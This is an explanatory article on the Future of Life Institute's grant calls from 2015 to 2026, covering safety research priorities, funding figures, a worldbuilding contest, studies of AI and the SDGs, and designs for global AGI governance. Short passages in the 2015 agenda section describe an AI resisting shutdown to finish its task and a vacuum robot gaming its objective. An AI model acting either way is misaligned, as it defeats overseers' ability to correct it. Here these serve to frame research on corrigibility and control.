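# Future of Life Institute calls for proposals on AI power concentration, global governance and positive futures, 2022 to 2026

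## The institute and its 2015 research categories

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organization that tries to steer powerful technologies toward benefit and away from large-scale harm. It focuses mainly on artificial intelligence but has also worked on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Five people founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the institute's president; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna; and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers did nearly all the work at first, but the institute now employs more than 35 people full time in the United States and Europe.

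Between 2022 and 2026, FLI invited proposals on what a good future with AI would look like, on global institutions to govern AI, on the danger that AI concentrates power in a few hands, and on bringing the public and religious communities into the debate. The size of that change can be judged against the start of FLI's grantmaking in 2015, when it had a research agenda and a first round of grants. That round went beyond computer science, although the agenda's headings for technical work were verification, validity, security and control. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), which announced the winners, described the institute's mission as including "developing optimistic visions of the future."

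### How a call for proposals works

A call for proposals, or request for proposals (RFP), is a funder's public invitation to apply for grants. The funder states the topics, the amounts, who may apply and how it will judge applications. Researchers write proposals to fit those terms, reviewers rank them, and the funder pays for as many of the best as its budget allows. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepts no unsolicited requests, according to its *Grantmaking work* page. Someone with an idea has to wait for a call, enter a contest, apply for a fellowship or collaborate on one of the institute's own projects. The published topics therefore matter more at FLI than at a foundation that accepts unsolicited requests.

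The 2015 call ran in two stages, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Applicants had until March 1 to submit 300 to 1,000 words, a draft budget and short biographies. Those who passed the first review had until May 17 to submit a full proposal. FLI planned to name the winners around July 1 and start paying them in September. It offered a total of $6 million, with most project grants between $100,000 and $500,000. It would fund only research aimed at making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable, and it gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then.

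### Verification, validity, security and control

FLI published a list of research priorities alongside the call. Participants at its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico had contributed to the list, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. The list became a journal article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Daniel Dewey, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Max Tegmark. The article groups computer science research by the ways a system can fail.

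Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Russell and colleagues pair it with the question "Did I build the system right?" A proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behavior satisfies requirements ψ. An engineer could verify the drone by proving that it never flies within five meters of a person (ψ) as long as the wind stays below 40 kilometers an hour, satellite positioning is accurate to two meters and the map shows every building (φ). Programmers had already verified some conventional software, including a complete operating-system kernel called seL4. AI systems are harder to verify because their designers only partly know the environment and because a system that learns keeps changing after the designers have finished.

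A verified drone can still do damage. If a gust of 60 kilometers an hour makes φ false, the proof no longer applies. The requirement may also be a bad one. If the company asks for as many parcels as possible inside customers' property lines per hour, a drone that drops them from the air into garden ponds meets the requirement. The paper's own example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as it can, which keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Validity is the work of ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways. It concerns the question "Did I build the right system?" A proof cannot answer that question because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

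Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorized parties. It is the only one of the four categories for which the paper poses no question. A thief who broadcasts false satellite signals to land the drone in his own yard has breached its security. Security relies on verification because many attacks exploit bugs that a proof would have ruled out. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, so one that assumes genuine satellite signals doesn't rule out the thief's attack.

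Control is about what people can do once the system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" An operator who sees the drone descending toward a playground needs a working link, enough time and enough information to take over sensibly. For vehicles and weapons, Russell and colleagues treat both the handover between machine and person and the choice of which decisions to leave to people as research problems.

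The second half of the paper applies the same four headings to AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. Verification now has to cover systems that rewrite themselves. Validity has to deal with the difficulty of writing down human values, so the paper suggests systems that infer preferences from what people do. Security also includes "containers" that confine a dangerous system. Control changes the most, because a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. A delivery drone, for example, can't make deliveries while it is off. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it does not resist correction in this way, and the paper asks for theory and experiments on how to build one.

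None of the four categories covers who should give an AI system its orders. A police force could use a fleet of drones to follow the government's critics, and the fleet could still satisfy all four.

### Economics, law and ethics in the same agenda

The paper discusses who benefits from AI and who is responsible for harm before it turns to computer science. Its first research topics are economic: when and in what order machines will take over particular jobs, how wages will change, and which markets, such as finance and insurance, AI could disrupt by predicting people's behavior. It also considers which policies would help, such as educational reform, a basic income or changes to the tax structure. The paper suggests that automation could make incomes more unequal, with the losses falling along lines of race, class and gender. It also questions whether output per person remains a useful measure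 for a largely automated economy.

The next category is law and ethics. Russell and colleagues write that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They ask what legal framework would let society keep the safety benefit. On autonomous weapons, they ask whether a ban is enforceable, what "meaningful human control" would mean, and whether oppressors or terrorists would come to prefer such weapons. The category also covers privacy, the professional duties of computer scientists, and criteria for judging any AI policy, such as whether anyone can check compliance and whether the policy can adapt as circumstances change.

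However, all the economic and legal topics fall under the paper's short-term priorities. The long-term half, on AI beyond human ability, has only the four technical headings. Taken literally, the agenda implies that computer scientists should handle very advanced AI, while everyone else deals with jobs, lawsuits and weapons in the short term.

The call did not require applicants to follow that division. Communications of the ACM reported that FLI would consider proposals in computer science, AI and machine learning, as well as public policy, law, ethics, economics, and education and outreach. The later calls on governance and power therefore extended a program that had been open to social scientists and lawyers since its first round.

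### The 2015 round in figures

Two donors funded this round. Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million after the Puerto Rico conference, and $6 million of that was for this round. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that had recently made AI risk a priority, added $1,186,000 after its staff read the first proposals and concluded that good ones would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the process in unusual detail, including complaints.

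Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million in total. Sixteen reviewers assessed the proposals, and on July 1, 2015 FLI announced 37 grants, funding about one applicant in eight and roughly 6% of the money requested.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists all 37 grants, and the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes what each team planned to do. The following split groups the grants by those descriptions.

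| Kind of grant | Number | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science projects | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60% |
| Projects in policy, law, economics, ethics, strategy and forecasting | 7 | $724,190 | 11% |
| Research center at Oxford and Cambridge | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Workshops, a summit and teaching | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

The computer science projects covered all four technical categories, but unevenly. André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to extend a verification tool he had already used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Russell's own project, on machines that learn what people want by observing them, falls under validity and received the largest project grant, $342,727. Paul Christiano received $50,000 for work on control, to study systems that do what a human operator would have decided if asked. Only one project,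 Benjamin Rubinstein's in Melbourne, had security in its title.

Among the other projects, Peter Asaro studied legal liability for autonomous machines, and Heather Roff studied human control over weapons. Michael Webb, at Stanford, worked on tax and subsidy policy for an economy moving toward full automation. The largest award of the round went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for the joint center with Cambridge. The center was to develop policies for governments and industry to adopt before AI surpassed human abilities, which was long-term policy work that FLI's agenda had left out.

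Some of the sorting is a matter of judgment. The table counts Bart Selman's and Michael Wellman's projects as computer science, though Selman used complexity theory to forecast how fast machines might pass human level, and Wellman simulated the risk that trading algorithms pose to financial markets. Moving both to the second row lowers the technical share to 57 percent. Counting part of the center's grant as technical would raise it, since the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as being for "policy and technical research." On any reasonable count, computer scientists received more than half the money, and a substantial minority went elsewhere.

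FLI's current grants page lists 34 grants for 2015, three fewer than the announcement. The 34 entries on its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page match 34 of the 37 lines in the annual report. The three missing recipients are Platzer, Roff and Francesca Rossi. Rossi worked on ethical principles for groups of people and machines that make decisions together. Because the page still mentions 37 researchers, the three grants were probably left off the page rather than canceled, and 37 is the better count.

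The totals also differ. FLI has reported $7.1 million, "about $7 million" and, on the current page, $6.5 million, while the itemized awards add up to $6.7 million. The three missing grants do not explain the lowest figure, because the total without them would be $6.1 million. The highest figure is close to the $7.19 million that the two donors made available, so it may be the budget rather than the amount awarded. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's donation for whichever areas proved most promising, and in 2018 it ran a second, smaller round of ten grants on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

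### How a topic list steers researchers

A call for proposals influences what researchers work on, through the funding it offers, and how they describe that work. Long Ouyang's winning proposal concerned program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a few examples of what the user wants, and he presented it as a way to achieve "valid behavior." The team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened its technical abstract by citing FLI's priorities document. Budget guidance also influences proposals. Based on reviewers' comments, FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Ten of the 32 project grants were below that amount, three of them by less than $2,000.

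This kind of influence can be shallow. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, the co-funder Open Philanthropy wrote that it had grown more worried about proposals that address safety in name while the researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway. Its staff thought that eight of the grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, who would probably have pursued similar projects without the call. They thought nine other grants supported promising projects that were unlikely to have happened otherwise. These are low-confidence judgments by a donor about its own grant, and FLI staff reviewed the text before publication. They do at least suggest that the call led some researchers to take on new projects, while some of the money went to work that would have happened without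 it.

The four categories also partly reflected what a circle of established researchers already considered worth doing. Russell co-wrote the agenda and then won a grant under it. Five of the people thanked in the paper for feedback (Dietterich, Parkes, Roff, Rossi and Selman) also won grants. This overlap is hardly surprising in such a small field, and Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the final panel meeting, thought the panel had judged on quality.

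Some applicants could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. Others considered withdrawing because the proposals were long and the likely grants small, and some strong teams dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason why few of the winning projects focused on deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI progress that followed.

The furthest-reaching effect may have been on other funders. According to Open Philanthropy, an official at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls. If a $7 million program can change the wording of a government call, its list of topics reaches researchers who never apply to FLI.

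## 2021 to early 2024: Positive futures become a grant topic

FLI was still a small organization in 2020. Its tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, show revenue of $482,479 for that year and contributions of $670.5 million for 2021. Nearly all of the 2021 money came from one person, and it let FLI fund work far from computer science, including fiction about the year 2045 and studies of maternal deaths in Africa.

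### Vitalik Buterin's donation

The donor was Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's profile *Future of Life Institute*, citing Politico, puts his gift at about $665 million in cryptocurrency, including Shiba Inu, a "meme" token that began as an internet joke. In May 2021 Buterin also sent more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and other meme tokens to Covid relief in India. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) valued that donation at an estimated $1.2 billion.

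Such figures multiply the number of tokens by the market price on the day of the gift. Selling a large share of all existing tokens lowers the price, so the cash raised can be much smaller. FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022. Subtracting both losses from the 2021 contributions leaves about $457 million. Even that may be too high, because FLI's net assets fell in 2022 by roughly $61 million more than its reported revenue and expenses account for.

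Most of the money had left FLI's books by the end of 2022. FLI's *2023 financial statement* lists $372.7 million in grants to charitable organizations in 2022 and only $11.6 million remaining at the end of that year. Yet FLI's *Finances* page describes the donation as partly an endowment, and reports that this endowment covered nearly all of FLI's $17 million in spending in 2024. Both accounts could be true if a related organization now holds the endowment and received much of the $372.7 million. The tax filings give this reading some support, since they list Tegmark's pay for 2023 and 2024 as coming from a related organization.

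Buterin attached no conditions and has no role in FLI's decisions. In 2015 FLI had relied on a second donor, but after 2021 it could choose a topic without first persuading an outside funder to pay for it.

### The $25 million program

In June 2021 the Future of Life Institute announced a multi-year, $25 million program on existential risk, meaning events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. The program was more than three times the size of the 2015 round but only about 5 percent of what the donation seems to have raised. AI was one of several sources of existential risk it covered, along with nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

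FLI divided the program into four areas. One covered work that directly reduces existential risk, such as aligning AI with human interests. Another aimed to prevent events that would wreck cooperation between countries, and a third supported institutions that improve it. The last was "shared positive visions for the long-term future." FLI reasoned that humanity will probably flourish or fail as a whole, so governments that can picture a future they all want have a reason to work together. By this reasoning, hopeful scenarios are also a tool for reducing risk.

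Technical researchers were still among the first to benefit. In September 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley, advertised FLI's new fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on existential safety. Doctoral fellows would receive $40,000 a year plus $10,000 for research costs, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), and FLI would pay shortlisted candidates' application fees at up to five universities. In 2022 FLI also funded research on the effects of nuclear war. Its first large effort on positive visions was a contest.

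### The Worldbuilding contest of 2022

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited individuals and teams to enter a worldbuilding contest by inventing a coherent fictional world set in 2045. FLI had held a worldbuilding event in 2019, which its staff credited with several of the institute's policy projects. They hoped the contest would produce more such ideas, find collaborators outside FLI's usual network and improve how FLI talked about risk. They worried that vivid warnings alone lead people to reject a technology outright, and they had few positive messages to accompany the warnings because so little work existed on what a good future with AGI would contain.

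Every entry had to be set in a world where AGI has existed for at least five years and is transforming the economy sector by sector. In that world, the United States, the European Union and China maintain an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. It has had no major war or other global catastrophe, and its future looks bright. The world had to be plausible and desirable, but not necessarily the most likely one.

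A complete entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point for each year
- two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045
- answers to 14 questions, most of them limited to 250 words
- an original piece of art, music, video or other non-text media

Only the first of the 14 questions, on how people had kept AGI "safe and controlled," fits clearly under the technical headings of 2015. Contestants had to explain whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest, how countries had avoided an arms race, who held decision-making power in the three large blocs, and whether wealth had become more or less equal. They also had to invent a social institution. FLI later funded research on several of these subjects.

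FLI advertised a prize purse of more than $100,000, but the prizes listed in its announcement total $60,000, plus up to $10,000 more that the judges could award. The listed prizes were $20,000 for first place, two second prizes of $10,000 each, five third prizes of $2,000 each and ten fourth prizes of $1,000 each. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries entered, with 352 members in total, and 20 worlds reached the final.

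First prize went to Mako Yass, a philosopher and designer in Auckland, whose world "To Light" features an AI-designed pill that greatly extends life and ends most diseases. One of the two second prizes went to "Core Central," which is more about who controls AI. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), "Core Central" was created by a joint team from two Cambridge research centers, one on existential risk (CSER) and one on the future of intelligence. The seven team members, all academics, had to agree on a single history of the next two decades.

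The Cambridge team chose a single centralized AGI system to govern its whole world. The ground rules describe an uneasy balance among the United States, the European Union and China, and the team used the central system to move its world past that balance and eventually "beyond" nation states. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised the entry's "realistic sense of multipolarity and messiness," meaning that several powers still pull in different directions along the way. A single system removes the danger of rival AGI projects racing each other, but it also makes control of that system extremely valuable and leaves a state that dislikes its decisions with no alternative. When FLI featured the entry in *Imagine A World*, its podcast series about eight winning worlds, FLI itself asked whether people would want a world beyond nation states, and it made clear that it endorsed none of the ideas.

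Several finalists also imagined new ways for people to govern themselves. A Kenyan team imagined "digital nations" that replace today's political divisions, and another finalist imagined a government chosen by lottery, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*.

Readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the rules. Some thought a world with ordinary politics five years after AGI was contradictory, because they expected AGI to lead to far more capable systems within a couple of years. One of the people responsible for the rule replied that such rapid progress is not guaranteed, and that the organizers had deliberately changed one thing at a time to get a scenario that was interesting but still possible to write about.

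Another commenter had a more practical worry, that contestants who must describe a good outcome will assume whatever makes it easy, such as slow progress or a simple solution to aligning AI. The commenter compared this to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about Covid. Writers would have imagined a milder virus and better masks, and a government that planned around those stories would have chosen the wrong policies. FLI could have reduced the problem by fixing the difficult assumptions in advance and asking contestants only for the actions that lead to a good result. Instead, its rules fixed the absence of war and catastrophe and left contestants to explain it, which suits a search for new ideas but is a poor way to find out which of them would work.

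### The Futures Program

FLI made this kind of work permanent in 2023, when it launched its Futures Program under Emilia Javorsky. The program's stated aim is to "guide humanity towards the beneficial outcomes made possible by transformative technologies." FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists the program's methods as storytelling, worldbuilding, scenario planning, research and forecasting. Staff use them to explore possible futures and then identify the policies, decisions and institutions that would lead to the good ones. The program also tries to involve people from many professions, communities and regions.

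In its first calls for proposals, the program asked for research instead of fiction. FLI issued two on February 14, 2024, one on global institutions to govern AI and the other on AI's effect on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The SDGs are 17 goals for 2030, with measurable targets, that all United Nations member states adopted in 2015. Target 3.1, for example, is to reduce maternal mortality worldwide to fewer than 70 deaths per 100,000 live births.

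### The argument behind the SDG call

*Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones, 2024) and the Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposals evaluating the impact of AI* make the same argument. People promise that AI will "eliminate poverty," "cure diseases" or "solve climate change." FLI believes these promises help drive a corporate race to build ever more powerful systems, and that the race creates growing risk.

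FLI gave no evidence for this causal claim, although the usefulness of the research depends on it. A company that builds larger models because customers pay for them, or because it fears a competitor, will not stop when it learns that smaller models could prevent maternal deaths. The promises may have more influence on legislators and the public, who tolerate the risks partly because they expect the benefits, so better evidence about those benefits could change their minds.

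FLI's next premise was that nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to deliver these benefits. The answer matters for policy. If existing models are good enough, it makes sense to adapt and use them. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, had argued that people had barely begun to explore what systems of the same generation as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do. If the obstacles are instead political or social, such as governments failing to cooperate, a more capable model won't remove them, and funders should spend their money elsewhere.

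FLI thought the published evidence could not settle the question because so little of it was independent. Vinuesa and colleagues had concluded in a 2020 overview that AI's net effect on the goals would be positive, but they also warned that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing positive results. FLI therefore wanted outside researchers to measure AI's effects instead of speculating about them.

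Each applicant had to pick goal 1 (poverty), 3 (health), 7 (energy) or 13 (climate), or a target under one of them. The researcher would measure AI's effect on it so far, including side effects of systems built for other purposes, and project whether AI would speed up progress, slow it down or make no difference by 2030. FLI offered $15,000 for a paper of about ten pages. Only nonprofit organizations could receive the money, and they could keep no more than 15 percent for overhead. Applications closed on April 1, and papers were due on September 13.

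FLI avoided a common bias in this field by allowing "no difference" as an answer. *Funding AI for Good* (2025), a study of 35 funding documents that represent about $410 million, found that some funders promise social benefit but design their programs around the technology. FLI's applicants did not have to build anything or show that AI was the solution. Reviewers judged the researcher's track record, the evaluation plan, the chance of valuable findings and the rigor of the projection. FLI's criteria did not require applicants to consult the people affected.

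A more serious limit of the method is that researchers can measure only what existing systems have done, and a projection to 2030 extends those measurements by six years. Neither shows how much a far more capable system would add. The studies could therefore show how much current AI helps, but not whether the world needs stronger AI.

### Would specialized AI be enough?

When the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced the grants on July 11, two months before the papers were due, Javorsky concluded that AI's benefits in health care, education and clean energy could "largely already be realized" by building systems for specific problems.

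This goes further than the call. Aguirre's remark was about GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Someone might agree with him that existing models are powerful enough and still doubt that specialized ones can do most of the work.

Maternal health is a good test for Javorsky's claim because the main causes of death are well known. *The role of AI in reducing maternal mortality*, a study protocol, attributes 25 percent of maternal deaths to severe bleeding, 15 percent to infection, 13 percent to unsafe abortion and 12 percent to high blood pressure. Doctors know how to prevent or treat all of these, but many clinics lack early warning, staff, drugs and transport. A program that estimates a woman's risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, needs her medical history and test results but doesn't need general abilities such as writing. *Artificial intelligence and the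 future of maternal and newborn health*, a 2026 review, reports that models of this kind often predict complications more accurately than older statistical methods.

The same review casts doubt on the word "already," because it found that most of the tools are still in development or early use and that most of the evidence comes from middle-income and high-income countries. A tool that predicts accurately in a well-equipped hospital may not save lives in a clinic without a blood bank.

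Supporters of general systems have a strong case, partly because of coverage. Every specialized tool needs its own data, developers, approval and maintenance. A rural nurse sees hundreds of conditions, perhaps working in a language no software company serves, and nobody will pay for a separate tool for each condition. One general model could help with most of them. *Can AI Bridge or Widen Maternal Health Inequities?* already counts large language models and chatbots among the technologies with a growing role in maternal care.

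They can also argue that general systems would speed up discovery. Known treatments will not cure a disease that nobody understands. A specialized program may predict the shape of a molecule, but a person still has to choose the question, interpret the result and plan the next experiment. A general system that did all of this well could advance many sciences at once and build the specialized tools too. If such systems would arrive years earlier without restrictions, then holding them back means that some people will die who could have been saved.

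The point about coverage is a strong reason not to rely on specialized tools alone, but it doesn't weaken Aguirre's position, because the nurse could use a general model that already exists. The argument from discovery is harder to answer because it concerns systems more capable than any the grantees could study. Its force depends on how fast discoveries reach people, and maternal health is a discouraging example, since women still die of conditions that medicine learned to treat long ago. The argument also omits the risks that made FLI want to slow the race. Javorsky's claim is therefore most plausible where the problem is delivering known remedies, and least plausible for incurable diseases and new energy technology, where much of the benefit depends on future inventions.

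### The ten grants

The two February calls together drew 130 entrants from 39 countries. FLI made 16 grants of $15,000 each, or $240,000 in total. About one in eight entrants succeeded, the same rate as in 2015, when the average grant was 12 times as large. The SDG call received more than 100 of the proposals, most of them from the Global South, and ten of its proposals won funding.

| Country | Lead researcher | Subject | Goal |
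|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Andrés García-Suaza | Jobs, household income and poverty | 1 |
| Slovenia | Marko Grobelnik | An AI-driven observatory on poverty | 1 |
| United Kingdom | Sumaya Adan | Poverty projects in low-resource settings | 1 |
| Ethiopia | Surafel Tilahun | Maternal and child health, health coverage | 3 |
| Kenya | Patrick Owoche | Maternal mortality | 3 |
| Nigeria | Oladoyin Odubanjo | AI in Nigerian health care | 3 |
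| South Africa | Nicholas Ngepah | Maternal mortality | 3 |
| India | Reeta Sharma | Cutting emissions and adapting to climate change | 13 |
| India | Surekha Tetali | Extreme heat | 13 |
| Serbia | Uroš Ćemalović | Education about climate change | 13 |

Seven of the ten lead researchers worked in Africa, Asia or Latin America, and Adan, who is from Kenya, worked at Oxford. The call produced no study mainly about goal 7, which covers energy, one of the fields in which Javorsky said specialized systems could deliver most of the benefits.

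FLI has published eight of the papers. Its list has no paper from the other two projects, which are from Nigeria and Ethiopia. FLI concludes from the collection that the most important AI projects for human problems still lack recognition and funding. That may well be true, but underfunded projects aren't necessarily effective.

### Two studies of maternal mortality

Ngepah, Saba and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on maternal mortality*, tried to measure AI's effect across many countries. They originally planned to compare countries with high and low maternal death rates between 2000 and 2022, then project the effect of different levels of AI adoption. A later, peer-reviewed version with the same title covers 70 countries from 1990 to 2022 and uses two statistical methods.

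One is difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose a country adopts AI and its maternal mortality falls from 300 to 200 deaths per 100,000 births, while in a similar country without AI it falls from 310 to 250. The first country improved by 100 and the second by 60, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference, 40 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. The estimate is correct only if both countries would have improved by the same amount without AI.

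The other method, an autoregressive distributed lag model, separates immediate effects from those that build up. In a simple version, mortality this year (*y*<sub>t</sub>) depends on mortality last year and on AI adoption (*x*) in both years:

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *a* + *r* · *y*<sub>t−1</sub> + *b* · *x*<sub>t</sub> + *c* · *x*<sub>t−1</sub>

The immediate effect of one more unit of AI is *b*. The long-run effect is (*b* + *c*) / (1 − *r*), because each year's improvement carries over into the next. With *r* = 0.8 and *b* = *c* = −1, an extra unit of AI prevents one death per 100,000 births at first and ten in the long run.

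The researchers concluded that AI adoption significantly reduces maternal mortality, but it is doubtful that their data can show this. One of the sources, the World Robotics database, counts robots, many of them in factories, where they have no direct effect on maternal care. Countries that install many robots also tend to have growing economies and better hospitals, and either could lower the death rate without AI in medicine. The study period also begins in 1990, decades before most of the diagnostic tools that the call was about. The result may reflect industrial development more than AI in health care.

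Patrick Owoche's team at Kibabii University looked at the same target in Kenya, where more than 350 women die per 100,000 live births. The grant was for a study of which AI applications work best, from programs that predict complications to remote consultations, followed by a projection to 2030. The published protocol with the paper's title describes a cross-sectional study, which observes people or clinics at a single point in time. This can show which tools Kenyan clinics use and what prevents others from using them, but not whether a tool reduced deaths. Clinics that can afford AI probably differ in other ways too, and there is no earlier measurement to compare against.

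FLI could not learn from either design whether specialized systems are enough. A direct test would give some clinics a specialized tool, others a general model, and a third group neither, then count deaths and serious complications in all three. Maternal deaths are rare enough, even in Kenya, that the trial would have to follow tens of thousands of births, which would cost more than $15,000.

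## February 2024: Designs for global institutions to govern AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued this call on the same day as its call for studies of AI and the SDGs, with the same grants and deadlines. It asked researchers to design global institutions to govern AI far more capable than any those studies could measure. *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* defines AGI as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. FLI took this definition from DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who uses it for artificial superintelligence. AGI usually implies human-level ability across many tasks, which is a much lower standard.

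FLI asked applicants whether the world would be safest with no AGI project, one or several, and which institution could keep it that way. It considered a future stable if AI advanced only as fast as thorough risk assessment allowed, whatever companies preferred. Applicants could instead propose a mechanism that would work for any number of projects, but FLI urged them to choose a number because it wanted concrete descriptions of a well-managed future. It acknowledged that most people assume trustworthy global governance is impossible, but hoped a convincing design would give governments a goal from which to plan backward.

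### No AGI project, one or several

Aguirre argues that nobody should build AGI if nobody can make it safe, loyal and beneficial. FLI took this to mean that governments should prevent anyone from running such a system until its developers can prove that it won't take control away from humanity or cause a catastrophe. One secret project could overtake every country that complied with such a ban, so FLI wanted ways to detect cheating and to build trust in the body that monitors compliance. It also wanted methods for estimating how much benefit more capable AI would add.

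A single AGI project would be dangerous if it succeeded. Aguirre imagines an AGI that obeys its operator perfectly. The operator would soon have more power than other governments could tolerate, and they might try to destroy the system, partly because they couldn't be sure that anyone really controlled it. FLI thought this could be avoided if either the great powers built the AGI together from the start or a new global institution took charge of it as soon as it existed.

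FLI listed more unsolved problems for this case than for the others. It asked whether the benefits should go to all of humanity or only to countries that signed the treaty. It also asked who would decide whether a private company may develop a radical way to alter the climate if the AGI discovered one. Other questions were how to keep spies, special interests or a bloc of countries from capturing the institution, where to put its facilities, and what would persuade a major power to give up so much sovereignty.

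Several AGI projects could keep one another in check, but only while none pulls far ahead. Here FLI focused on how to divide decision-making power. It asked how much power an assembly of states should have compared with administrators and scientists, and whether Vanuatu should have the same weight as Japan, which has more than 350 times as many people. It also asked whose values a global institution would promote, and how to leave room for religion and dissent.

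In all three futures, the institution must be able to detect cheating. Arms-control specialists call this verification. FLI's 2015 agenda used the same word for mathematical proofs about software, which can't reveal a data center that a country has hidden.

### The hackathon with the Foresight Institute

In February 2024, FLI and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, also collected designs through a two-day hackathon for researchers in AI, policy, law and economics. *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2024) describes the three winning designs, which the judges chose for effectiveness, realism and likely benefit.

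The Flourishing Foundation, a laboratory that would help companies design products around well-being instead of "engagement," won the $10,000 first prize. Two other teams received $5,000 each. The Transformative Simulations Research Institute would run war games and role-playing exercises about how people might react to very powerful AI. The Global Deliberation Coordinator would bring together a representative sample of the world's population to discuss decisions for governments, companies and international organizations.

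None of the three designs could find or stop a dangerous AGI project. The Global Deliberation Coordinator consults people directly, which offers an alternative to arguing over how many votes each country gets, but a government that dislikes the outcome could ignore it. By May 2024, the organizers reported that all three teams were turning their designs into real institutions.

### The six funded proposals

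The call for research proposals probably attracted fewer than 30 entries, since most of the 130 entrants to the two February calls entered the one on the Sustainable Development Goals. FLI funded six proposals, for a total of $90,000. The table compares the designs as the researchers first proposed them, based on FLI's summaries, which the grant-search site Granted AI reproduces.

| Proposal | Who decides | What it monitors | How it enforces rules | AGI projects |
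|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Bullock: Global AGI Agency | The US, the EU and China, together with leading companies | AI models, through government evaluations | Subsidies and partnership, with no stated penalty | More than one |
| Katharina Zuegel: Fair Trade AI | A certification scheme | How developers create and use AI | Presumably the loss of a label | Any number |
| Haydn Belfield: International AI Agency and "CERN for AI" | Participating countries | Large concentrations of computing power | Limits on chip imports | One shared facility |
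| José Villalobos Ruiz: treaty on misaligned AGI | Countries that join the treaty | Compliance with the ban | Left for the research to settle | None that is misaligned |
| Joel Christoph: International AI Governance Organization | Member states, with council seats reserved for the major AI powers | AGI development worldwide | Severe sanctions on "rogue" projects | None at first, then one |
| Joshua Tan: network of public laboratories | A multilateral institution | The network's laboratories | No stated penalty | Several |

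Zuegel, at the Forum on Information and Democracy in France, modeled her proposal on Fair Trade certification of coffee and cocoa. Fair Trade certifiers check how producers treat workers and the environment, and shoppers who care about this pay more for labeled goods. A similar label could influence a company that sells AI to cautious customers, but it would have little effect on a government or company that expects to gain more power from AGI than customers could give it.

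Tan, an American researcher at Oxford, started from Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's idea of a multilateral network of publicly funded laboratories that put humanity's safety first. Tan planned to work out how to set up the network and to solve problems he saw in its incentives and operation. Such a network does not rely on a single laboratory, but it still needs a way to deal with private companies that stay outside it. FLI's page lists finished papers from the other four projects but none by Tan or Zuegel.

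### Belfield: from a shared laboratory to an American-led alliance

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, had proposed two institutions that would reinforce each other. One was an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. The other, modeled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN, would bring scientists from many countries together at one site, where all the largest AI training runs would take place.

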